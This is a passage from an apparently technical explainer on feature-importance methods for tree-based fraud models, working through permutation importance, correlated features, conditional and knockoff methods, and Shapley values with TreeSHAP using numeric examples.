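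In any finite sample, the held-out score of such a feature falls a little above or below zero. A slightly negative score means the shuffled values happened to predict better than the real ones. A clearly negative score is rarer and can arise when the model gets the direction of a relationship wrong, so that b and β have opposite signs.

Some analysts set negative scores to zero. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (Sun, Jiang and Wang, 2026) does this before averaging over 100 splits of the data. Setting them to zero makes a useless feature's average score positive, because negative errors no longer offset positive ones. It probably made little difference in this study, since even the weakest of the four features had about 18% of the total importance. The most important feature's share was 0.395 when the study used out-of-bag rows and 0.389 when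 it used separate held-out rows.

The choice of rows matters more for deep trees. If a fully grown tree for Y = X + Z + noise is trained on so many rows that every new row has a close neighbour, X and Z both score 2 on held-out rows. On the training rows, the tree has memorised every outcome, so its error starts at zero. Shuffling X destroys both the signal from X and the memorised noise, which raises the error to 4. Z has only two values, so shuffling it leaves half the rows unchanged and raises the error only to 3. Scoring on the training rows therefore brings back some of MDI's bias towards continuous features. Fisher and colleagues prove that training and scoring on the same data can be safe if the class of models is restricted enough for the sample size, but fully grown trees are hardly restricted.

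The held-out formula also explains why a poor model gives uninformative scores. If heavy regularisation shrinks a true coefficient of 3 to 0.5, the feature scores 3 instead of 18, and if the model doesn't use the feature, it scores zero however strong the real relationship. Scikit-learn's user guide *Permutation feature importance* warns that a feature with low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one, and advises checking the model's held-out accuracy first. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows more generally that the error in the score grows in proportion to the gap between the fitted model and the best possible predictor, provided that the shuffled rows still resemble real data. A low score from a poor model correctly describes how little that model relies on the feature, but it is weak evidence about whether the feature is related to fraud.

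### The choice of loss

The ninefold gap between the two features above depends on squared error. With noise of variance 1, the mean squared error is 1 before shuffling, 19 after shuffling x₁, and 3 after shuffling x₂. Four common ways of reporting the change are:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ relative to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in mean squared error | 18 | 2 | 9 times |
| Ratio of mean squared errors | 19 | 3 | 6.3 times |
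| Rise in root mean squared error | 3.36 | 0.73 | 4.6 times |
| Ratio of root mean squared errors | 4.36 | 1.73 | 2.5 times |

Only the first row stays the same when the outcome gets noisier. If the noise variance were 4, the ratios of mean squared errors would fall to 5.5 and 1.5, even though the features' effects would be the same.

In classification, a loss that counts mistakes changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. If shuffling lowers a mule account's fraud score from 0.95 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.5, the error rate doesn't change. The error rate is also insensitive when fraud is rare. Only 2.6% of the accounts in Ahmad and Deodhar's data were mules, so a shuffle that made a model miss all of them, without adding false alarms, would raise the error rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. Breiman and Adele Cutler stopped using misclassification in 2003 because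 it was too volatile with many variables, according to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*. They recommended the margin, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the others. *Interval Prediction of Annual Average Daily Traffic on Local Roads* (2025) mentions variants based on the margin and on AUC as more stable for imbalanced data. A bank that judges its models by the area under the precision-recall curve could reasonably use the drop in that area as its importance score.

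### Interactions count more than once

When features work together, each one's score includes the whole of their joint effect. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, under squared error, a feature's score for a perfect predictor is the average squared change in the prediction when that feature is shuffled. Suppose y = x₁ · x₂, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Shuffling x₁ to x₁′ changes the prediction by (x₁ − x₁′) · x₂, whose square averages 2 × 1 = 2, and x₂ gets the same score. In an additive model with independent features and no noise, halving the scores and adding them gives the variance of y. Here it gives 2, although the variance of y is 1.

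The two warning flags from earlier show the same thing. Fraud occurs exactly when one flag is on and the other is off, so shuffling flag A gives half the accounts the wrong value and raises the error rate from 0 to 50%. Shuffling flag B, or both flags independently, has the same effect. MDI divides the credit for the pair between the flags, but permutation importance gives each flag full credit. Permutation scores therefore aren't shares of a whole, and adding them up doesn't give the importance of a group of features. To measure that, analysts can shuffle the group's columns together.

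### What repeated shuffles measure

A single shuffle can give a misleading score. Suppose the model y = 3x predicts perfectly and the evaluation data have four rows, with x equal to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Of the 24 possible orderings of the column, four leave every row's value unchanged and give a score of 0, sixteen give 18, and four change every row's value and give 36. The average is 18, which matches the formula. Fisher and colleagues instead average over all pairs of different rows, which gives 24 here. Excluding the pairing of a row with itself removes a bias towards zero that becomes negligible in large tables.

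Software averages over a few random orderings because there are usually too many to try them all. The default in scikit-learn is five, according to a copy of its code distributed by Debian. Analysts often plot the spread of these repeated scores as error bars, but the spread measures only the variation from shuffling. In the four-row example, averaging all 24 orderings removes that variation, but a different four rows could still give a different score.

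*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) gives one confidence interval for the error from shuffling, with the data held fixed, and another for the error from sampling the rows. The second interval uses the row-to-row variation in the loss increase. If shuffling account age raises the loss by 0.02 on average over 10,000 accounts, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.026. Neither interval accounts for how much the score would change if the bank retrained the model.

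*Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) includes some of that variation. It retrains the model in each of five folds and shuffles each feature 200 times per fold, which gives 1,000 error ratios per feature. The 2.5th percentile of these ratios was above 1 for only one feature, the share of the data in the largest class. The table had just 86 rows, so the other features may have had effects too small to detect.

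### Significance tests

The test that needs the least computation reuses the shuffles and applies to one fitted model. If account age were unrelated to fraud and to all the other columns, its real ordering would be one more random ordering. The p-value is therefore the share of orderings, including the real one, whose error is no higher than the real error. If 2 of 99 shuffles give an error no higher than the real column's on held-out rows, then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

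In 2010, André Altmann and colleagues proposed a different test, in which the analyst repeatedly shuffles the outcome instead of the feature, retrains the forest and recalculates the scores. A feature's p-value is the share of its recalculated scores at least as high as its original score. A feature with many possible splits keeps that advantage in the retrained forests, so the comparison accounts for it. However, shuffling the outcome breaks its link with every feature, so a small p-value does not show that the feature adds any information beyond the others. When a table has thousands of mostly useless features, analysts can avoid retraining by using the negative scores. These arise mainly by chance, so their sizes indicate how large a positive score could be by chance alone.

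Hooker and Mentch point to their earlier method for testing whether a feature adds something. They shuffle the feature in the training data, retrain the forest and check whether its predictions on unshuffled rows change significantly. They shuffle the column instead of deleting it so that both forests have the same number of features.

Analysts can also repeat the splitting, training and scoring, and apply a t-test to the resulting scores. Because the training sets overlap, the scores are not independent, and an ordinary t-test understates the uncertainty. To correct for this, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio add the ratio of test rows to training rows to the factor 1/B in the variance of the average, where B is the number of splits. With 25 splits and 90% of the rows used for training, the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.151, which nearly doubles the standard error. Burk, Ewald and colleagues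 (2026) offer this test in the R package *xplainfi* and cite recommendations for 10 to 15 resamples or for 25.

Testing many features requires a further correction. If a bank tested 58 useless columns at the 5% level, about three would pass by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by 58 and requires a p-value below about 0.0009. A test based on shuffling would then need at least 1,159 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with n shuffles is 1/(n + 1). Burk and colleagues suggest that exploratory work can instead limit the expected share of false positives among the selected features.

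## Permutation importance when features are correlated

Correlations between features affect permutation scores in two ways. First, shuffling one column creates rows that could never occur, so the model has to extrapolate to combinations of values unlike its training data. Second, importance is split among features that carry the same information, so each can look unimportant even when the information matters a great deal. Extrapolation often raises the scores of correlated features, while splitting lowers them, and a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

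### Impossible rows

In the bank's table, an account can't have more distinct senders than incoming transfers. But shuffling the sender counts can give a quiet account with 3 transfers the 40 senders of a busy shop. The training data contain no such account, so the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

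*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a stricter case, in which one feature is computed from others. The density of light in a telescope image is the logarithm of the image's total brightness divided by its width times its length. Shuffling only the density column leaves almost every row with a density that doesn't match its brightness, width and length.

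### How duplicates share credit

Suppose feature A has variance 1 and the model is 3A. Shuffling A gives a score of 2 × 3² = 18. If we add an exact copy, A′, and train a model that splits the coefficient equally, as ridge regression would, the new model is 1.5A + 1.5A′. It makes the same predictions on every unshuffled row. Shuffling A now moves the prediction half as far, and because the error is squared, the score falls to a quarter, 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. A′ also scores 4.5, so the two scores add up to 9, half of the original 18.

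Shuffling both columns in the same order keeps them equal in every row, so the score is 18 again. Conditional permutation importance draws new values of A that are consistent with the rest of the row. Because A′ determines A, the values don't change and the score is zero. Refitting importance is also zero, because a model trained without A learns 3A′ and predicts just as well.

| Measure | A, with no copy in the table | A, with the copy | A′ |
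|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling one column | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Shuffling A and A′ together | – | 18 for the pair | 18 for the pair |
| Conditional permutation | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Refitting | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Without a copy, refitting gives half the shuffling score because the retrained model can only predict the mean.

Each of these scores correctly measures something different, but acting on them one column at a time is risky. A bank that deleted both columns because each had a refitting importance of zero would lose all the information the model used. With more copies, the ordinary score becomes misleading too. If there are four identical columns, each has a coefficient of 0.75 and scores 1.125, less than an unrelated feature with a coefficient of 1, which scores 2. This can also happen when features are not exact copies. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*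 recounts Bradley Efron's finding that, in gene data on prostate cancer, many different combinations of genes could support the prediction, so individual genes could score low.

### A simulation with a known answer

Hooker and Mentch, whom Siyu Zhou joined for a 2021 version of the paper, tested how much extrapolation distorts the ranking. They generated data from an equation with ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

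Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂. Hooker and Mentch correlated those two with a Gaussian copula, drawing pairs of normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.9 and replacing each number with its percentile. They then trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 rows, and repeated the experiment many times. Based on the coefficients, x₁ to x₅ should be equally important, and x₉ and x₁₀ should rank above them.

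When all the features were independent, the forest, the neural network and the linear model all ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the forest and the neural network ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear model still ranked the features correctly.

In a second version they lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. They varied the correlation and used between 100 and 5,000 rows. In small samples, even a modest correlation made the pair rank too high. Adding rows eliminated this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

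### Why the linear model escapes

The linear model fits a plane to the data, and the plane has the same slope in regions without data as in regions with data. Each feature's permutation importance therefore still depends only on the feature's coefficient and variance.

A forest has no such plane, so shuffling can give a positive score to a feature that has no effect on y. Hooker and Mentch show this with the simpler equation y = x₁ + noise, where x₂ has no effect but is strongly correlated with x₁. In a row where both features are 0.1, y is about 0.1. If shuffling changes x₂ to 0.9, a tree that splits only on x₁ still predicts about 0.1. But some trees split on x₂, because it was a good substitute when x₁ wasn't among the candidates. Those trees put the row in a leaf with training rows whose x₂ is near 0.9. Because the features are correlated, x₁ is also near 0.9 in those rows, so the trees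 predict about 0.9. If three trees in ten do this, the forest predicts 0.34 instead of 0.1, and x₂ gets a positive score.

This doesn't explain why x₁ and x₂ both rise in the ten-feature equation, where they matter equally. There, a row with a high x₁ nearly always has a high x₂, so y rises almost two units for each unit of x₁. A split on either feature captures most of their joint effect, so the trees split on the pair more often. This makes the leaves narrower, and the forest flattens the relationship less at the edges of the data than it does for x₃. Scoring tree by tree adds to the problem. In a simplified forest where half the trees have learned 2x₁ and the other half 2x₂, it gives x₁ and x₂ each twice the score of x₃. This fits Hooker and Mentch's finding that out-of-bag scores were especially inflated in small samples.

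Neural networks fail in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the simpler equation, the networks' predictions were similar where there were data and diverged where there were none. Each network's arbitrary fluctuations in the empty corners increase its error after shuffling, which raises the importance score.

### Which question each alternative answers

Several methods avoid some or all of the impossible rows, but they also change what the score means.

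| Method | Question | Extra cost compared with ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation | How much does this model gain from what the feature adds to the others? | A way to draw realistic new values for each feature |
| Knockoffs | The same, usually with a significance test | A synthetic copy of every feature |
| Refitting | How much accuracy would we lose if we didn't have the feature? | At least one new training run per feature |
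| Shuffling a group | How much does this model rely on these features together? | Almost none, but someone must choose the groups |

*Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) illustrates the choice with a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If doctors will use only one test, the company should pick the one that predicts the disease better on its own. If doctors already use an established test, the company should pick the one that adds more to it, even if that test is weaker on its own.

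In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues likewise argue that the higher scores of correlated features are a bias in some applications and useful in others. A geneticist may want every marker near a disease gene to score high, because the cluster helps locate the gene. They also found that ordinary unscaled scores were unbiased when no feature was related to the outcome.

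### Conditional permutation

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, start from the hypothesis that an ordinary shuffle tests. Shuffling a column leaves the data's distribution unchanged only if the column is independent of both the outcome and the other features. A high score may therefore reflect a link with the other features, which is usually not what the analyst wants to know. To test only for a link with the outcome given the other features, they shuffle among similar rows:

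1. Choose the features to condition on. In their simulation, these are the features whose correlation with the one of interest is at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, collect the thresholds at which the tree splits those features.
3. Extend each threshold across the whole table, so that together they form a grid of cells.
4. Shuffle the feature of interest among the out-of-bag rows within each cell, and record the rise in the tree's error.
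5. Average the result over all trees.

If a tree splits the bank's transfer count at 10 and 50, for example, the procedure swaps sender counts only among accounts on the same side of both thresholds, so an account with few transfers can no longer receive a busy shop's sender count.

Strobl and colleagues compared ordinary and conditional shuffling on twelve features, the first four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. The coefficients were 5, 5, 2 and 0 for the correlated features, −5, −5, −2 and 0 for the next four, and 0 for the rest. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. With conditional shuffling, the two correlated features with coefficient 5 scored almost the same as the two independent ones with coefficient −5. The correlated features with coefficients 2 and 0 still scored higher than their independent counterparts, but by much less.

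Strobl and colleagues regard the near-equal scores as a success because they match the sizes of the coefficients. The scores also suggest that the grid only partly conditions on the other features. In this design, the other three correlated features explain about 87% of each correlated feature's variance, so under the true equation, full conditioning would give a correlated feature only about 13% of an independent feature's score.

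Debeer and Strobl later corrected several faults in the software. The original version was slow, missed U-shaped relationships between continuous features, and conditioned on more features as the sample grew. Its scores also varied too much between simulated datasets. The new version chooses the conditioning features separately for each tree. It sorts each feature's values into the bands between the tree's thresholds, then runs a chi-squared test on each pair of features, which can detect relationships of any shape. By default, it conditions on features with a p-value below 0.05. On a dataset of 310 protein fragments, it ran more than ten times as fast as the original.

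The p-value cutoff controls how conditional the score is. At a cutoff of zero, the method conditions on nothing and gives ordinary permutation importance. A high cutoff makes the grid so fine that few rows have others to swap values with, and every score shrinks. Debeer and Strobl recommend computing the scores at several cutoffs, none above 0.2, and checking which features rise or fall in the ranking.

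### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, generated without using the outcome. Swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, so the knockoff relates to the other features as the original does. This requirement is stricter than drawing a plausible new value. David Watson and Marvin Wright use knockoffs to test a feature's importance. They replace the feature with its knockoff, record the change in loss on each held-out row, and test whether the average change is above zero.

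Burk and colleagues demonstrate it on 5,000 simulated rows with y = 2x₁ + x₃ + noise. The features all have variance 1, and x₂ has no effect but a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Their random forests gave these scores:

| Feature | Ordinary shuffling | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (coefficient 2, correlated with x₂) | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| x₂ (no effect, correlated with x₁) | 0.152 | 0.004 |
| x₃ (coefficient 1, independent) | 1.82 | 1.87 |
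| x₄ (no effect, independent) | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Ordinary shuffling gave x₂ a small but clearly positive score because of the stand-in effect. With knockoffs, its score was close to zero and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The score for x₁ also fell by more than half because x₂ contains much of the same information, even though x₁ is the most influential feature in the equation.

The main difficulty is generating the knockoffs. This is quick if the features follow a joint normal distribution, but a bank's table mixes counts, amounts and yes/no flags. Burk and colleagues' package can instead draw new values with a special kind of random forest that handles mixed columns, though this takes more time and memory.

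### Refitting and shuffling groups

Refitting the model without a feature avoids impossible rows because the new model doesn't use that feature. For the 58 columns in Ahmad and Deodhar's study, refitting once per column on each of 10 to 15 resamples would take 580 to 870 additional training runs. The score also compares two different models, so it describes the data and the training method better than it describes the model the bank uses.

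Very small refitting scores can be misleading, even when they are statistically significant. In Burk and colleagues' example, neither x₂ nor x₄ affects the outcome, but removing either one raised the forest's error very slightly, and the tests found both increases highly significant. Such differences may arise because removing a column changes the forest's random choices and can change how many features it considers at each split.

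Hooker and Mentch's version of refitting shuffles a feature's column before retraining the model. They applied it to a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, using 14 features to predict the number of rentals. Temperature ranked high on ordinary out-of-bag importance but low after retraining, probably because the dataset also records a "feels-like" temperature, which replaced most of the lost information.

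For a least-squares linear model, Hooker and Mentch prove that the conditional score is 2b² times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't explain, where b is the feature's coefficient, and that the refitting score is approximately half of that. A correlation of 0.9 with one other feature leaves 19% of the variance unexplained. A feature with variance 1 and a coefficient of 3 then has a conditional score of 3.42 and a refitting score of about 1.71, while its ordinary permutation score remains 18.

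Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this loss of credit as serious as extrapolation. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.94, the feature with coefficient 3 has a lower conditional score than an independent feature with coefficient 1. The model's predictions still respond three times as strongly to the correlated feature, and the correlation may not last. If fraudsters started sending many transfers from a single account, the bank's sender and transfer counts would be less closely correlated, and it would matter which of them the model used.

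Zhu and Apley propose moving each feature only a short distance from its real value, recording the change in the prediction, and adding up these small changes along paths through the data. The importance score is the variance of the accumulated effect. For a linear model in which the feature has coefficient b, the score equals b² times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. Computing the score requires neither retraining nor a model of the features.

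Shuffling correlated columns together is a simpler way to recover the credit they share. In a linear model where x₁ and x₂ have variance 1, coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, each feature scores 2 when shuffled alone, but the pair scores 7.6 when shuffled together. If one coefficient is −1, the pair scores only 0.4, because the two effects nearly cancel in real rows. Group shuffling still creates impossible rows if the group is correlated with features outside it, so the bank would need to put senders, transfers and any other measure of account activity in the same group.

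### Shuffling residuals on a normal scale

Borgonovo and colleagues developed a form of conditional permutation that works with any model. It builds on an earlier proposal by Fisher and colleagues to predict a feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. Those shuffled errors can still push a value outside its possible range, such as a negative number of senders. The newer method prevents this by working with ranks:

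1. Convert every column to a normal scale by replacing each value with the normal score at the same percentile.
2. Predict the feature's normal score from those of the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) across rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the row's predicted score.
5. Convert the result back to the value at the same percentile of the original column.

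For example, an account at the 90th percentile for number of senders has a normal score of 1.28. If the score predicted from its other columns is 1.10, its residual is 0.18. If the permutation then gives it another account's residual of −0.30, its new score is 0.80, and the method assigns it the sender count at the 79th percentile. That count is still plausible for an account with so many transfers.

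Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the features. A Gaussian copula means that the columns are jointly normal after the conversion in step 1, so any two have a straight-line relationship with an even spread. U-shaped relationships and hard limits, such as the rule that senders can't outnumber transfers, break this assumption. Yes/no columns also fit poorly, because many rows share the same rank.

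Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation, in which the correlated pair meets the copula assumption by design. Ordinary shuffling again inflated the forest's scores for x₁ and x₂, but the neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. Hooker and Mentch had found inflated scores for their neural network, possibly because they trained it with different software. The residual method gave scores close to the correct conditional ones for the linear model and the neural network, and more variable scores for the forest.

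### The Boston housing results

Borgonovo and colleagues also trained three models on the Boston housing data, which have 506 rows and 13 features. The scores were most distorted in a linear regression with products of pairs of features, although it also predicted best, with a test R² of 0.92. Its top feature under ordinary shuffling was the share of land zoned for large plots, which scored about 220. The residual method reduced this score to 0.72, and knockoffs on the normal scale reduced it to 54. The residual method also reduced the score for the crime rate from about 95 to 0.65.

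The score of 220 is suspicious even without a comparison. House values in the data have a variance of about 84, so using the price of a randomly chosen house as each guess would give a mean squared error of about 169. Shuffling one column made the regression worse than this, so it was predicting implausible prices.

Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect for the forest and the neural network. The forest's ordinary and restricted scores were similar. For the neural network, the methods agreed on the main features, but the ordinary score for access to highways was about four times the residual method's score.

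That fourfold gap could arise without any extrapolation error. Conditional scores fall whenever other features carry the same information. In a well-behaved linear model, the score would drop by the same factor if the other features explained three quarters of the feature's variance. The gap between ordinary and conditional scores can therefore reflect shared information, extrapolation error or both, and only a case as extreme as the 220 clearly indicates extrapolation.

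These results seem to reverse Hooker and Mentch's, in which correlation distorted the forest's scores but not the linear model's. The product terms explain much of the difference. A plain linear model has the same slopes everywhere, but a product of two features can become very large at a combination that never occurs. A forest's prediction is an average of training outcomes, so it stays within the range of prices seen in training. This limits the forest's errors in regions without data, though it can still favor the wrong feature, as the ten-feature simulation shows. Boston housing has no known correct ranking, so a small gap between the scores can't prove that the forest's ranking is right.

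### Testing for extrapolation

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a check that analysts can run before paying for a conditional or refitting method. It measures how far each shuffled row lies from the training rows that determine its prediction:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the table and train a random forest. This column is independent of everything else, so it serves as a baseline.
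2. Shuffle one feature and send the altered rows through the trees.
3. For each row, average its distance to the training rows in the same leaves.
4. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead.
5. Randomly swap the two distances within each row many times, and count how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value.

A low p-value means shuffling the feature moves rows unusually far from the data. In simulations with 500 rows and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for the correlated pair were around 0.0001, and the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected a pair made from the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. With a correlation of 0.25, the result was less clear, and ordinary shuffling barely inflated the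 scores.

Foote and Krizanc judge the test by whether low p-values coincide with large gaps between ordinary and conditional scores, so their evidence is ambiguous in the same way as the Boston comparison. The test also measures only how far shuffled rows are from the data, and a distant row can still get a sensible prediction. A low p-value is therefore a reason to compute a conditional score, not proof that the ordinary one is wrong.

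The test weakens as the number of features grows, because the distances between rows become more alike. In Foote and Krizanc's simulations, which had 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, it increasingly missed dependent features, whichever distance formula they used. They solve this by first combining correlated features into a few summary features. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven summaries, and the test gave its lowest p-values to three that were still correlated with the others. A bank with 58 columns has far more rows than any of these tables, but larger samples helped only slightly in the simulations.

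## Shapley values for tree ensembles

Permutation importance scores a feature over a whole table, so an investigator can't use it to learn why the model flagged a particular account. Shapley values take the gap between that account's prediction and the average prediction and divide it among the features.

### Dividing one prediction

Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is the prediction we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. We reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. The Shapley value of feature j is its average credit over all possible orders:

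φ(j) = average over all orders of [ v(features before j, and j) − v(features before j) ]

The 20-account tree from the section on MDI predicts a fraud probability of 1 for an account that is under 90 days old and has a high pass-through share. The average prediction is 0.4. If we know only that the account is young, we expect a prediction of 0.7, because 7 of the 10 young accounts are fraudulent. If we know only that its pass-through share is high, it is equally likely to be young or older. The prediction is 1 if it is young and averages 0.1 if it is older, so we expect 0.55.

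| Order | Credit to account age | Credit to pass-through share |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Pass-through share first | 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 | 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.375 | 0.225 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the full gap between 1 and 0.4. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists this as one of four properties that only Shapley values have together. The others are that features with equal contributions get equal values, that a feature which never changes v gets zero, and that the values for a sum of models are the sums of the values for each model. The last property lets an analyst explain a boosted model one tree at a time.

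Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, also criticize MDI because a feature's score can fall when a model changes to rely more on that feature. In their example, fever and cough occur in four equally common combinations. Model A predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so it relies more on cough. Model A's tree splits on fever first, which gives cough an MDI of 800. Model B's tree splits on cough first, which lowers cough's MDI to 625. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's Shapley value rises from 30 in model A to 35 in model B.

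### Why trees make it fast

A table with 58 columns has 2⁵⁸ possible sets of known features, or about 288 quadrillion. TreeSHAP, the algorithm by Lundberg and his co-authors, computes exact Shapley values without listing these sets, because a leaf's contribution depends only on the features tested on the path to it. If we know such a feature, the account either passes its tests or fails them. If we don't, the algorithm multiplies by the fraction of training rows at that split that went toward the leaf. For the leaf that holds the seven frauds, the fractions are 0.5 for age and 0.7 for the pass-through share, so it contributes 0.35 to v when we know neither feature, 0.7 when we know only age, 0.5 when we know only the pass-through share and 1 when we know both.

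TreeSHAP moves down each tree and tracks the total weight of the feature subsets that reach each node. It keeps a separate total for each subset size because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. For T trees with L leaves, depth D and M features, this reduces the running time from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

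*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) calculates a feature's Shapley value without tracking set sizes. It treats each of the other features as known with probability p, calculates the feature's expected credit at eight values of p between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average. On 12 XGBoost models, the method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. XGBoost adopted it in version 3.3.0, according to the library's June 2026 release notes.

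### How to fill in an unknown feature

The definition of v(S) does not specify how to set the features outside S. Independent sampling, also called marginal or interventional, takes their values from randomly chosen rows, regardless of the values of the features in S. Conditional sampling, also called observational, draws them from their distribution given the features in S.

The choice between independent and conditional sampling matters even for the model f(x) = x₁. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the row we want to explain. If we know only that x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0 under independent sampling and 0.9 under conditional sampling.

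| | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x₁ known) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ known) | 0 | 0.9 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45 |

Independent sampling correctly gives x₂ no credit, since the model never uses it. But as Borgonovo and colleagues point out, it has the same extrapolation problem as ordinary shuffling. It pairs x₂ = 1 with values such as x₁ = −1, which is more than four standard deviations from the value the correlation predicts. Conditional sampling avoids such rows but gives x₂ nearly half the credit.

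Aas and her co-authors defend conditional sampling because v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction given what we know. They warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, meaning ones far from the conditional values, even for a linear model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the conditional values as the standard. They distinguish a real-world attribute from the number entered into the model. Changing the x₂ input does not change the x₁ input, however closely the two attributes are related in the world, so independent sampling is the right choice for questions about the model.

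Their argument is convincing for a bank that wants to know what its fraud model does. Conditional values are better suited to questions about the data, but they require estimating how the features depend on one another for every set S. For their gene data, Chen and colleagues instead used independent sampling and replaced the lasso model with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients, and therefore the credit, over correlated genes.

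### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

The version of TreeSHAP described so far follows neither rule exactly. It fills in unknown features using the training counts stored in the tree, and its results depend on where each split is in the tree.

Suppose one of the ten older accounts in the 20-account tree also has a high pass-through share, bringing the total to eight. When we know only that the account is young, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives an expected value of 0.7, because seven of the ten young accounts have a high share. Independent sampling gives 0.4, because it uses the eight in 20 across all accounts. Account age then gets 0.225 and the pass-through share 0.375, exactly the reverse of the values above.

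Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two trees that compute the same function and still get different path-dependent values. The output is 2.03 whenever x₂ is negative. When x₂ is positive, the output is 1 for negative x₁ and 2 for positive x₁. One tree splits on x₂ first and the other on x₁ first. Of the training rows, 33% have both features negative, 39% have both positive, 27% have only x₁ negative and 1% have only x₂ negative. For a row with x₁ negative and x₂ positive, the prediction is 1 and the average is 1.74, which leaves −0.74 to divide:

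| Method | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Independent sampling, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The discrepancy arises, for example, when we know x₂ but not x₁. The tree that splits on x₂ first discards the rows with negative x₂ before it reaches x₁, so it averages over the remaining rows and gives an expected value of 1.59. The tree that splits on x₁ first averages over all rows and gives 1.40. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two first splits reduce impurity almost equally, which means a slightly different sample could produce either tree. More training data would not bring the path-dependent values closer to those from independent or conditional sampling.

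Path-dependent TreeSHAP is still the most widely used version because it is fast, according to Wettenstein and colleagues. Analysts may also use it by accident, because SHAP, a popular Python package, defaults to it when they don't supply a set of background rows. If they do, the default is independent sampling, according to the package's documentation. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, and the running time of independent sampling grows in proportion to their number. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a method that processes the trees and background rows in advance, so that the running time depends on the number of explained rows plus the number of background rows instead of their product. For 10,000 accounts and 1,000 background rows, that is 11,000 units of work instead of 10 million.

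By default, SHAP values are in log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest classifier, so their sizes are not comparable.

### Movement in the prediction or loss of accuracy

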